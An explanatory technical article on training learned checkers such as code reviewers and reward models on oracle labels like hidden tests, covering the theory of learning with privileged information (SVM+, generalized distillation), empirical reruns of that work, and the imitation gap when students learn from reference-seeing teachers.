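# Training checkers with ground truth they will not have in use

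## Checkers, oracles and information available only in training

A checker is a learned model that judges whether work is correct. The work may be a mathematical solution, a computer program or a written report, and it usually comes from another AI model. Research papers also call checkers verifiers, critics, judges or reward models. Developers use them to choose among candidate outputs, to decide which outputs a person should review, and to provide a training signal for other models.

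To train a checker, a developer needs examples of work with trusted verdicts. An oracle is a source of such verdicts, such as an answer key, a calculator, a set of unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one) or a proof checker (software that confirms every step of a formal proof). A task is checkable if an oracle for it exists at acceptable cost, and uncheckable otherwise. Many developers would like to train a checker on checkable tasks and then use it where they have no oracle.

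### A code reviewer trained on hidden tests

Suppose a company wants an automatic code reviewer. An AI coding agent reads a bug report and writes a patch, a proposed code change. The company runs tests on the patch that neither the agent nor the reviewer can see, then trains the reviewer to predict, from only the bug report and the patch, whether the patch passed. Later the company asks the reviewer whether the design document for an unbuilt software system is sound. There is no code to run, and a flaw in the design may not become apparent until the system has been operating for years.

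Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built the coding half of this example in *SWE-RM*. They collected records of coding agents working on real software problems, and labelled each record by running tests that fail on the faulty code and pass once the fault is gone. They then trained a model to take the whole record as input and output YES or NO. In use, the model runs no code, and its score is the probability it assigns to YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

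In this arrangement the test results are privileged information, meaning information available during training but not when the trained model is in use. Learning theory has a formal framework for using such information. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI faces the same gap with its deployed code reviewer. The checks OpenAI runs while training code-writing models can use extra information about the task, whereas the reviewer that engineers use must work with ambiguous code and incomplete specifications.

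The simplest way to use privileged information in training is only to produce the label. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), each training example consists of a task, a candidate solution and a label of 1 or 0 for whether the candidate matches the reference solution. The checker never sees the reference. A richer method shows the reference to a second copy of the model. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use this copy as a teacher that writes feedback on an attempt, and train a student to reproduce the feedback without seeing the reference.

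Labels also differ in how much of the work they cover. A test result is an outcome label, a single verdict on the finished patch. A step label is a verdict on one step of the reasoning, such as the agent's decision to blame a particular function. A checker that scores each step is called a process reward model. Step labels are expensive to collect by hand, but an answer key can be used to estimate them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes one way to do this. A model completes a partial solution N times, and the latest step's score is the share of completions that reach the reference answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the step scores 0.75.

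Oracles can also be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing every public test is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct, because the tests cover only some inputs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that programs which compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while test suites err mostly by accepting faulty code. A reviewer trained on test results learns to predict those results, even where the tests miss faults.

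### How checkers are scored and used

A false accept is incorrect work that the checker passes. Suppose 80 of 100 patches are wrong and the checker passes eight of them, a false accept rate of 10%. If it also passes 15 of the 20 correct patches, then eight of the 23 patches it passes are wrong, or more than a third. At the same false accept rate, this share is higher when correct work is rarer.

AUROC does not require choosing a passing mark. It is the probability that a checker scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shum and colleagues' best mixture of training data produced a checker with an AUROC of 0.805 on work by the coding agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.755 on work by a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max.

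In best-of-N, a system samples N candidate solutions and keeps the one that the checker scores highest. Shum and colleagues used this method with N at 32 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The share of problems solved rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for the weaker agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger one.

A good best-of-N result does not guarantee a good AUROC. Shum and colleagues found that two early versions of their checker gave almost the same best-of-N gain, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but differed by 0.095 in AUROC. When they used each version as a training signal for a coding agent, one produced steady improvement and the other led to collapse. Best-of-N depends only on which candidate scores highest, while training uses the scores of all the candidates.

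That kind of training is reinforcement learning. A model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests. Gupta and Joshi give the rule that a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, applies to a group of attempts at one task:

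advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so the update makes the passing attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

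A learned checker can replace the program as the source of reward. Incorrect work that the checker accepts then earns reward just as correct work does. Reinforcement learning can also train the checker itself, rewarding it whenever its verdict agrees with the oracle's.

### Three settings that look alike

Papers on checkers often describe their results as progress beyond tasks with simple automatic checks. That description covers settings with very different demands.

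| Setting | What the checker sees | Oracle for the task | Code reviewer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based checking | Task, work and a correct answer | Exists, and the checker sees its answer | Compares a patch with the engineers' own fix |
| Reference-free checking of a checkable task | Task and work | Exists, but is hidden from the checker | Judges a patch without the test results |
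| Reference-free checking of an uncheckable task | Task and work | None | Judges a design document |

In successive rows of the table, the checker first loses the oracle's information and then has to judge a different kind of task. Either change can lower performance, and an experiment that makes both at once cannot separate their effects.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) use reference-based checking to try to extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and code to subjects such as medicine, law and economics, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Their checker, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned from 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times its size. It receives a question, a reference answer and the last line of a response, and decides whether that line matches the reference.

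The checker worked well as a source of reward. A model trained on its scores answered 31.2% of held-out college exam questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for a model rewarded by exact matching. The advantage grew as training examples increased from 20,000 to 100,000, with accuracy rising from 30.8% to 35.0% under the checker and falling from 26.2% to 16.9% under exact matching.

None of this shows whether a checker can judge a design document. The checker of Su and colleagues has the correct answer when it judges, so it only needs to recognise whether two phrases mean the same thing. Their tests on unfamiliar benchmarks measured the model that answers questions, not the checker, and those benchmarks all have answer keys. Their evidence that model verdicts agree closely with one another also comes from short reference answers, about four words long for the exam questions and 30 to 50 words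 for school mathematics. They leave longer answers and olympiad-style proofs to future work. The company has no reference to supply for a design document. Even if its engineers wrote a reference design, a sound alternative might differ from it on every page.

### What the reference was worth

Several experiments isolate the effect of losing the reference by removing it and leaving the task unchanged. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about solar-cell research, with reference answers computed from a database of 45,441 device records. They had three general-purpose models grade the same 4,530 responses with and without the reference answers, and measured agreement with the true verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Without the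 reference answers, Claude Opus 5.5's kappa fell from 0.982 to 0.557 and its false accept rate rose from 0.1% to 11.1%. The false accept rate of the much smaller Qwen3-14B rose from 10.3% to 45.7%.

These questions are unusually hard to judge by reading. Many require a median or a count across a large body of papers, and retrieved passages barely helped Claude (kappa 0.576). On the reasoning problems in *VerifyBench* (2025), the loss was smaller, roughly 5 to 18 percentage points of accuracy for most models.

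Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer an explanation. A reference turns judging into comparison. Without one, a checker must in effect solve the problem again and see whether its own answer agrees. They model a checker that finds the right answer with probability c among k possible answers, and whose mistakes are independent of the candidate's and spread evenly over the wrong options. Its AUROC is then

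1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

With four options, a checker that solves 70% of problems reaches 0.8, and one that solves 25% is at chance. If the checker and whoever produced the work tend to make the same mistakes, the checker does worse than the formula predicts. The model leaves out cases where a quick local test exposes an error, such as mismatched units, and Chen and colleagues say it does not cover open-ended tasks.

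For code, the missing information can be impossible to get by reading. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, calibrated a code judge at Meta by rewriting its instructions until its verdicts agreed better with test results. Without the engineers' own fix to compare against, the calibrated judge caught 5 of 13 failing patches. They then told another model which patches had failed and asked it to explain each failure from what the judge could see. That model declined for 12 of the 13 because the patches looked correct. Two teams of human engineers did no better, missing 33 and 32 of 36 faulty patches when they spent about five minutes on each task.

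Training alone cannot supply evidence missing from a checker's input, but sometimes the input can be improved to include it. The engineers at Meta saw only a title, a summary and the patch. In contrast, Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with access to the whole codebase and permission to run code caught more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms.

### Why anyone wants a checker for uncheckable work

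Yang and colleagues describe how answer checking and program execution have driven much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and code, because they let developers score huge numbers of attempts without a person reading any of them. Much valuable work cannot be checked this way. Shahidi and colleagues observe that even in programming, tests cannot verify most of what coding agents now produce, including reorganised code, speed improvements and open-ended fixes.

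In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. People agree on what a good solution is, each solution takes seconds to check, and many can be checked at once. The check also tracks quality closely and can rank solutions by degree as well as pass or fail them. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how well the task meets these conditions. He also notes that people can make a task checkable by doing research in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a test suite. Some tasks remain hard to check. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate.

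A design document does poorly on most of Wei's conditions. Experienced engineers disagree about designs, a careful review takes hours, and evidence of whether a design worked arrives late and is hard to separate from everything else that happened to the project. If a checker's skill at judging patches carried over to designs, the company would have a fast, cheap signal of design quality, where it now has almost none.

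### Correctness or its usual company

Whether that can work depends on what the reviewer learned from the test results. It may have learned to recognise correctness by working out what the code does and whether that meets the request. Or it may have learned features that accompany correctness in patches, such as a small change, an edit to the file named in the bug report, or a confident summary. Both rules can fit the same labels and achieve a good AUROC on new patches, but they may give different verdicts on design documents. The reviewer may also have learned a real skill, such as tracing how a program executes, that has little use on a document with no program in it.

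Misleading features can raise a judge's score even on checkable tasks. Chen and colleagues show that a judge whose scores are based only on how hard each question is can exceed an AUROC of 0.5 when results are pooled across questions, because easy questions have more correct answers. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question removes that advantage.

In the solar-cell experiment by Han and colleagues, one of the six systems graded answered from memory, with no access to the literature, and was right 4.2% of the time. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and ranked it the best of the six. Qwen3-14B had also written those answers, so shared misconceptions may account for part of the error. Claude was much less likely to accept wrong answers in ordinary text, but it accepted 46.6% of those from a system that queried the database directly.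 Nobody had trained these models as checkers on this material, and training against an oracle might have prevented these errors. To find out whether such training had worked for design documents, the company would need trustworthy verdicts on a sample of designs, which the hidden tests cannot provide.

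## The theory of learning with privileged information

Besides a verdict, each run of the hidden tests in the code-reviewer example records which tests failed, what errors they raised and how far the program got before it stopped. The company has this record for every training patch, but the reviewer will not have it in use. In the 2000s, learning theorists began asking whether such details can improve a model that must later work without them.

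### Triples and slack

In ordinary supervised learning, each training example is a pair (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its correct label. *A New Learning Paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) replaces the pair with a triple (x, x*, y), where x* is privileged information about the same case. The learner may use all three items in training, but the rule it produces takes only x as input.

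*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) uses surgery as an example. x is what doctors know before the operation, y is the outcome three weeks later, and x* covers complications during the operation and symptoms in the first two weeks. Hospitals have x* for past patients but not for the patient about to be operated on. For the code reviewer, x is the bug report and patch, y is pass or fail, and x* is the record of the test run.

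Since the final rule cannot take x* as an input, x* has to help in some other way. Vapnik's idea was that it can indicate how hard each training example is. His algorithm, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each case a score w·x + b and predicts from the sign of the score. Let y be +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The SVM aims for y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 on every example, so that each one falls on the correct side with some margin. The slack ξ of an example is the amount by which it falls short. A passing patch with a score of 1.4 has no slack, one with a score of 0.3 has a slack of 0.7, and one with a score of −0.5, on the wrong side, has a slack of 1.5. Training minimises

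½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

where the first term favours a wide margin and C sets the price of slack.

SVM+ replaces each separate slack with a correcting function, w*·xᵢ* + d, which computes the slack from the privileged information. In the version that Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) give in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, the algorithm minimises

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·xᵢ* + d)

subject to two constraints for every training example:

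yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + d)

w*·xᵢ* + d ≥ 0

The constant γ limits how complicated the correcting function can be. With 200 patches, an ordinary SVM has to estimate 200 slacks (one allowance for error per patch) as well as its decision rule. If x* consists of five numbers, SVM+ estimates five weights and an offset in place of the 200 slacks. Two patches with the same x* get the same slack. If patches that failed only a timing-sensitive test tend to be hard to classify, the correcting function can give all of them a large slack, so the decision rule does not have to change to fit them. After training, the developer discards the correcting function and keeps w and b.

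*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) describes this as using the privileged data to learn which examples are easy and which are hard, then using that knowledge to train a classifier on the ordinary data. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) cites a proof that an ordinary SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution if each training example has a suitable weight, which means that privileged information in SVM+ changes how much each example counts.

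### Why slack affects the speed of learning

Suppose the best rule in some class misjudges 25% of patches, a second rule misjudges 26%, and their mistakes are independent. On 1,000 training patches, the second rule should make ten more errors on average, but chance typically shifts that gap by about 20 up or down. The second rule therefore looks at least as good as the best one roughly three times in ten.

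Now suppose an ideal teacher tells the learner whether the best rule judges each patch correctly. The learner can then discard any rule that misjudges a patch the best rule gets right. Each patch has a 19.5% chance of eliminating the rival, so the rival has about one chance in 50,000 of surviving 50 patches.

The same reasoning gives the general rates. A rule whose error rate exceeds the best by ε must err on at least a share ε of the cases that the best rule gets right. It survives n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which becomes small once n is well above 1/ε. The rules that survive therefore have an excess error of order 1/n. A learner that can only count errors has an excess of order 1/√n in the worst case, because random fluctuations in an average shrink at that rate. Ignoring constants, the two rates give:

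| Training examples | Excess error at rate 1/√n | Excess error at rate 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The fast learner does as well with 100 examples as the slow one does with 10,000. Vapnik and Izmailov compare 320 examples with 100,000. Both learners' error rates approach that of the best rule in the class, so if that rule misjudges a quarter of patches, learning faster will not bring the error rate below a quarter.

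Vapnik and Vashist proved the fast rate for a learner that receives the true slacks of the best rule. A test suite can't supply these slacks, because it shows whether a patch is correct, not whether the best possible reviewer would judge it correctly from its text. A real teacher can only offer some x* from which a simple function can estimate the slacks. That function also has to be learned, and Vapnik and Izmailov note that in standard situations this happens at the slow rate. They describe the idea that a good teacher can choose x* to speed up this learning as a guess.

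### The conditions for a fast rate

Pechyony and Vapnik turned the guess into a theorem about a simplified relative of SVM+. Their algorithm picks a decision rule and a correcting function together, and penalises the pair whenever the rule's loss on an example exceeds the correcting function's. They showed that the rule's error approaches that of the best rule at rate 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, under these conditions:

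- Some decision rule has a loss no greater than the correcting function's on every example that can occur, for at least one correcting function in the class.
- Some correcting function reproduces the losses of the best decision rule exactly, on every example that can occur.
- Correcting functions that look better than any decision rule can match incur a penalty that stays above a fixed minimum.
- Learning the rule and the correcting function together is itself an easy problem, in the sense that no pair is nearly as good as the best pair while behaving very differently from it.

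The second condition is demanding because it requires x* to contain enough information to predict exactly where the best possible reviewer goes wrong. If the condition fails, Pechyony and Vapnik still get a rate of 1/n, but towards a bound set by the chosen correcting function, which may be higher than the error of the best decision rule.

They also construct a problem in which the teacher makes a large difference. It has four possible cases, a best rule with error 1/4 − 2ε and a very different rival with error 1/4 + ε. An ordinary learner needs many examples to tell the two rules apart. The teacher describes the cases so that every correcting function the rival can match has an error of at least 1/2, which makes the rival easy to reject. The guaranteed advantage holds when the number of examples, n, is between 12 and 1/(18ε²), which is about 555 when ε is 0.01. Above that, the ordinary learner's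 guarantee also improves to 1/n, so privileged information gives only an early advantage, even in a problem built to favour it.

Thirteen years later Sharoni and Sabato found an error in the proof. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the VC dimensions of the decision rules and the correcting functions. VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of cases its rules can label in every possible way. Sharoni and Sabato constructed two classes of dimension d whose combination has dimension 3d, not 2d. They also proved a corrected upper limit of about 13.77(d + d* + 1), where d is the dimension of the decision rules and d* that of the correcting functions. The combined dimension still grows in proportion to the sum, but with a larger constant.

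Sharoni and Sabato also show that, for classification scored as right or wrong, the guarantee with privileged information can beat the ordinary guarantee only if d* is at most about 2.25 times d. Their sufficient condition for an improvement never holds when an ordinary rule fits every training label, as large neural networks often can. These are worst-case results about one algorithm. They suggest that privileged information might still make training computationally easier, for instance by identifying outliers to ignore.

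### Generalized distillation

SVM+ ties the method to one kind of classifier. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, proposed a version for any classifier that outputs probabilities. They combined Vapnik's framework with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions. Their generalized distillation has three steps:

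1. Train a teacher to predict y from x*.
2. Compute the teacher's soft label for each training example, sᵢ = softmax(teacher's scores / T). A soft label is a set of probabilities over the possible answers.
3. Train a student that sees only x, using both the true labels and the soft labels.

The student minimises the average over training examples of

(1 − λ) · loss(yᵢ, student's prediction) + λ · loss(sᵢ, student's prediction)

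The temperature T controls how close the soft labels are to 0 or 1. If the teacher scores a pass at 2 and a fail at 0, the soft label for a pass is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 4. The imitation weight λ runs from 0, where the student trains only on the true labels, to 1, where it trains only on the soft labels. Because the loss is cross-entropy, the two terms are equivalent to a single loss with a blended target. For a patch that passed, a teacher probability of 0.6 and a λ of 0.5 give a target of 0.8. The loss then penalizes the student less for giving that patch a low probability of passing than it would with a target of 1.

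Soft labels thus partly play the role that slack played in SVM+. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that the student can learn faster from them because a probability contains more information than a yes or no. They assume a rate for each stage of learning and conclude that the student benefits only if the teacher's class of rules is simple, its error is low, and the student learns from the teacher faster than the 1/√n rate.

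Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four simulations to test when this happens. In each, x had 50 features, and they trained logistic regressions on 200 examples and tested them on 10,000. They repeated each simulation 100 times with T and λ both set to 1.

| Privileged information x* | Teacher, using x* | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
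| Noise-free version of the features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Values of the three features that determine the label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Values of three relevant features that differ for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first simulation, random noise had flipped some labels near the boundary. The distance showed which labels were doubtful, and the teacher's soft labels carried this information to the student. In the third, the teacher's predictions depended on the same three features every time, so the student could learn to ignore the other 47. Both students learned something about the relation between x and y that still held at test time.

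The gain in the second simulation was not statistically significant. The student's inputs were noisy, and the clean features contained no information about the noise, so they could not help the student remove it. In the fourth simulation, the relevant features changed from one example to the next. A teacher given only those features had an easy task, but no linear rule on all 50 features could reproduce its answers. *Gaussian Process Classification with Privileged Information by Soft-to-Hard Labeling Transfer* (2018) repeats this simulation with other methods, also with little gain, and points out that x* gave the values of the relevant features without identifying which features they were.

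The teacher was at least 90% accurate in all four simulations, so its accuracy did not indicate whether the student would improve. A developer also has to ask whether the student could match the teacher's predictions using only its ordinary inputs, x. A theorem in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) assumes that the learner can do this when the teacher is useful.

### Whether the gains come from the privileged information

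Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran several of the experiments behind the method's reputation. They repeated the first simulation above with more training data. Distillation raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 examples, from 92% to 95% with 500, and from 94% to 95% with 1,000, but made no difference with 2,000.

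Provodin and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on handwritten digits, where the teacher saw full images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student saw versions reduced to 7 by 7. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer, the advantage disappeared. The comparison at 50 passes also left out the teacher's own training, which took another 50 passes.

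Another method, TRAM, trains a network with two output branches, only one of which receives x*. The branches share their early layers, which are supposed to learn useful information from x*. Provodin and colleagues replaced x* with zeros and got the same performance, so the benefit came from the network's design. Anyone who claims a gain from privileged information can easily run this control.

They then tried both methods on four real datasets. In one, the task was to predict whether an online shopper would buy a product, with clicks and additions to the basket as x*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the teacher scored 73.2, an ordinary model without privileged information scored 63.1, and the distilled student and TRAM each scored 62.9. Neither method gave a clear benefit on any of the four datasets, although the teacher was better than the ordinary model on all of them.

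Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence that privileged information works in realistic settings, though they accept that they have not shown it to be impossible. Their results fit a narrower claim, that privileged information helps little when training data is plentiful. The theory predicts faster learning, and three of their datasets had roughly 90,000 to 900,000 records, so two-layer networks had little to gain from learning faster. The reruns with small samples do show a gain, although in simulations where x* was unusually informative.

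An industrial study, *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022), had reported better results. It used a teacher that saw both x and x* to train students to rank search results. On three public datasets, the students beat ordinary models by 9.5%, 3.7% and 4.5% on a standard measure of ranking quality. When the teacher saw only x, the students gained at most 1%, so distillation alone does not explain the improvement. Teachers that saw only x*, as in generalized distillation, helped on one dataset but made students 5.4% and 15.0% worse than ordinary models on the other two. Those teachers lacked information that the students had, and predicted poorly.

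Yang and colleagues also found that the most predictive privileged features were not the most useful. They compared three kinds of privileged information about products on Amazon search logs, with purchases as the label. The table gives ranking quality relative to an ordinary model, which is set to 1.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the results page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
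| Whether the shopper clicked | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the shopper added the product to the basket | 2.292 | 1.073 |

Adding a product to the basket is almost the same as buying it, and it produced the best teacher but the weakest student of the three. All three students still beat the ordinary model, and the differences between them were small. The pattern was clearer on public data, where Yang and colleagues generated an artificial feature and varied how well it predicted the label. As the feature became more predictive, the student improved at first, then got worse.

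Yang and colleagues explain the decline with a linear model in which y depends on the ordinary features, some hidden features and noise. Revealing a hidden feature to the teacher helps by explaining some of the variation in y that would otherwise look like noise. But it also gives the teacher one more quantity to estimate from the same labelled data, which makes its predictions less stable. Because the most important features are revealed first, each addition helps less than the last and adds more instability. Yang and colleagues' example has ten hidden features with weights from 10 down to 1. If we also assume ten ordinary features, 30 labelled examples and 970 unlabelled ones, then by their formula the student's squared error in estimating the ordinary features' weights is about 321 with no hidden features revealed, 200 with six and 254 with all ten.

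This result depends on the unlabelled examples. The teacher produces soft labels for them, so the student learns from 1,000 examples instead of the 30 an ordinary model would have. Provodin and colleagues set the number of unlabelled examples to zero in the same model and found that distillation then made the estimates slightly worse. They attribute most of the reported gain to the extra data. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had similarly found that, on photographs, soft labels for 50,000 images helped the student but distillation on the 300 labelled images did not.

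*PG-SFT* (2026) cites the finding about overly predictive features, along with newer work in which privileged teachers biased their students' solutions or suppressed self-correction, as a reason to use privileged signals selectively. General theory has developed more slowly. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier guarantees each depend on a particular algorithm, and that researchers have often conflated two questions. The first is how much better a model could do if it had x* in use, which they call the potential of the information. The second is how much of that advantage remains without x*, which they call its realization.

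They propose a way to estimate the potential from training data, before choosing a final model. The estimate compares how much x* reduces training error with how much complexity it adds to the rules that use it. In their tests on two kinds of statistical model, the estimate tracked the actual gains. High potential does not guarantee a gain, because converting the privileged model into a deployable one could discard everything it learned. In Amazon's data, information about the basket had very high potential, but the student achieved little of the possible gain.

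### Test results as privileged information

The simplest checkers, such as Shum and colleagues' code reviewer, learn only from a verdict. In the triple notation, x* then equals y. A teacher that sees y can predict it perfectly but gives the student no extra information, because the student already has y as its training label.

Generalized distillation makes this easy to see. A teacher whose only input is the verdict must give every passing patch the same soft label, and likewise every failing patch. If those labels are 0.9 and 0.1, and λ is 0.5, the student's targets are 0.95 for every pass and 0.05 for every fail. This is label smoothing, a routine variant of ordinary supervised learning. In SVM+, a correcting function of the verdict has only two values, one for passing patches and one for failing ones, so it cannot separate hard patches from easy ones. Running the tests on more patches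 would still help, but only by providing more labelled examples. The fast rates are therefore no reason to expect a checker trained on verdicts to do better than any other classifier trained on the same labels.

The theory gives some guidance about which other parts of the test record can help. Repeated runs match its assumptions most closely. Some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass or fail at random on the same code. If a patch passes six runs out of ten, its recorded verdict is unreliable, and the reviewer should not have to fit it exactly. This resembles the first simulation, where the privileged information identified doubtful labels. The share of tests that failed could serve a similar purpose, because a patch that fails one test in 200 is probably harder to judge by reading than one that fails them all. Using a single number also keeps the correcting function simple.

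Knowing the location of an error in training is useful if the reviewer learns from it where to look. If most faults in a project involve unchecked inputs, a teacher that knows where each fault is can direct the student to the code that handles inputs, much as the teacher in the third simulation directed the student to three features. If the locations follow no pattern that a reader could find in the patch, the situation is closer to the fourth simulation, and knowing the locations in training may not help with the next patch.

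For some failures, including most of the failing patches in the experiment at Meta, x contains no evidence of the failure. Those patches resemble the second simulation. A fuller test log would improve the teacher's predictions but not the student's.

A reference solution is the richest of these sources and carries the same risk as the basket data at Amazon. A teacher can judge a patch almost perfectly by comparing it with the engineers' own fix, but the student has no fix to compare it with. Recent work on distilling models that solve problems, rather than checkers, suggests a similar risk. In *DOPD* (2026), students did worse when the teacher was given only the final answer than when it was given nothing, while hints about the steps of a solution raised scores by 8.3 and 10.4 points. *VC-OPD* (2026) also finds, for questions about images, that the teacher's score does not determine how much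 the student learns.

The value of privileged information depends on how much work it takes to label data. Automatic tests can label hundreds of thousands of patches, so a company can often get the same benefit by collecting more labels. Privileged information should matter more when each label takes an engineer an afternoon and comes with written reasons. The theory doesn't give a usable threshold between these cases for a model with billions of parameters, because the VC dimension of such a model is far larger than the number of examples in a typical training set.

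All these guarantees also assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Vapnik and Izmailov draw every triple independently from one fixed probability distribution and measure error on new cases from it. Pechyony and Vapnik's conditions constrain a rule only on examples that can occur under that distribution. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that a teacher could prepare its student for changes it expects at test time, but they give no bound for that case. Bounds for changed distributions need further assumptions about how the old and new cases are related. For the company, the fast rate would mean needing fewer patches to reach the best available rule for patches. Design documents have zero probability under the distribution that produced the patches, so the theorems don't constrain that rule's verdicts on them.

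## Distilling a teacher that sees the answer

A teacher that sees the reference can pass on explanations as well as verdicts, as in Wu and Raghunathan's method. For the code reviewer, the teacher would read the hidden test log and write reviews, and the student would learn to write those reviews from the bug report and patch alone. The student could learn more from explanations than from verdicts, but explanations can also contain facts that the student cannot establish.

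### The imitation gap

Suppose patches A and B both raise the time limit on calls to a payment service from 30 to 60 seconds, in response to bug reports that payment calls time out. The hidden test logs show that the service responds in 45 seconds in A's project and 90 seconds in B's. A teacher that reads the logs passes A and fails B. The student sees the same text in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

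Among training patches that look like these, suppose 70% pass and 30% fail. If the student gives them all a pass probability of p, its average loss against the teacher's verdicts is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The best the student can do is to output the teacher's average verdict.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named the difference between such a teacher and its student the imitation gap. They proved the averaging result for agents that choose actions. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove it for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let z be everything the student sees, including the text so far, and let r be the privileged information. If the teacher's next-token probabilities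 are q(· | z, r), the best student's are

p*(· | z) = the average of q(· | z, r) over the values of r that occur with z

The remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's output and r given z, which is how much information r adds about the output beyond what z provides. In the example it is 0.88 bits per verdict, and training cannot remove it.

Averaging is harmless when the score is a probability of correctness. Of the patches that look like A and B, 70% pass, so 0.7 is the right score for anyone who sees only the text. A student trained on plain pass and fail labels would learn to give the same score.

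The student cannot average two written justifications. For A, the teacher writes that the patch works because the service responds in 45 seconds, and for B, that the patch fails because the service takes 90. The student learns to write the first review 70% of the time and the second 30%. Every review it writes then includes a response time that is not in the student's input. That time is wrong in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), compared with 30% if the student always wrote the more common review.

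The most useful review would say that the patch works only if the service responds within 60 seconds, and that someone should measure the response time. The teacher never writes that review because it already has the measurement, so the student never learns to write it.

The order of the output also matters. If the student writes its explanation before its verdict, it bases the verdict on whichever response time it has just written, so its final probability of a pass is close to 1 or 0. The 0.7 appears only as an average over many sampled reviews.

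### When the student can recover the hidden facts

Robotics researchers met this problem before language-model developers did. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a privileged driving agent in CARLA, a city traffic simulator. This agent saw the exact layout of the scene and the position of every road user. It then taught a second agent that saw only camera images. The student was the first system to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. A camera image usually shows where the road and the other cars are, so the student could recover most of the information its teacher had used.

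Weihs and colleagues give an example where recovery is impossible. An agent chooses among four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and these rewards are shuffled each time. A teacher that sees behind the doors always opens the one with the reward of 2. A student that imitates the teacher can't see behind the doors, so it opens one of those three at random and gets −2/3 on average. It never learns to open the coded door because the teacher never needs to, just as the reviewer never learned to ask for a measurement.

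As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues propose selective imitation. They train an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's actions from the student's inputs alone. The student imitates the teacher where this model predicts well and learns mainly from reward elsewhere.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide*, measure how far a task is from meeting the condition. Their measure, decodability error, is one minus the probability of the most likely hidden state given everything the student has observed, with the result averaged over situations. For the timeout patches it is 0.3. They prove that if the student forms correct beliefs about the hidden state, and total reward is scaled to at most 1, imitation lowers its total reward by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps of a task. In simulated walking tasks, distillation did worse relative to ordinary reinforcement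 learning as they added random noise to the robot's movements.

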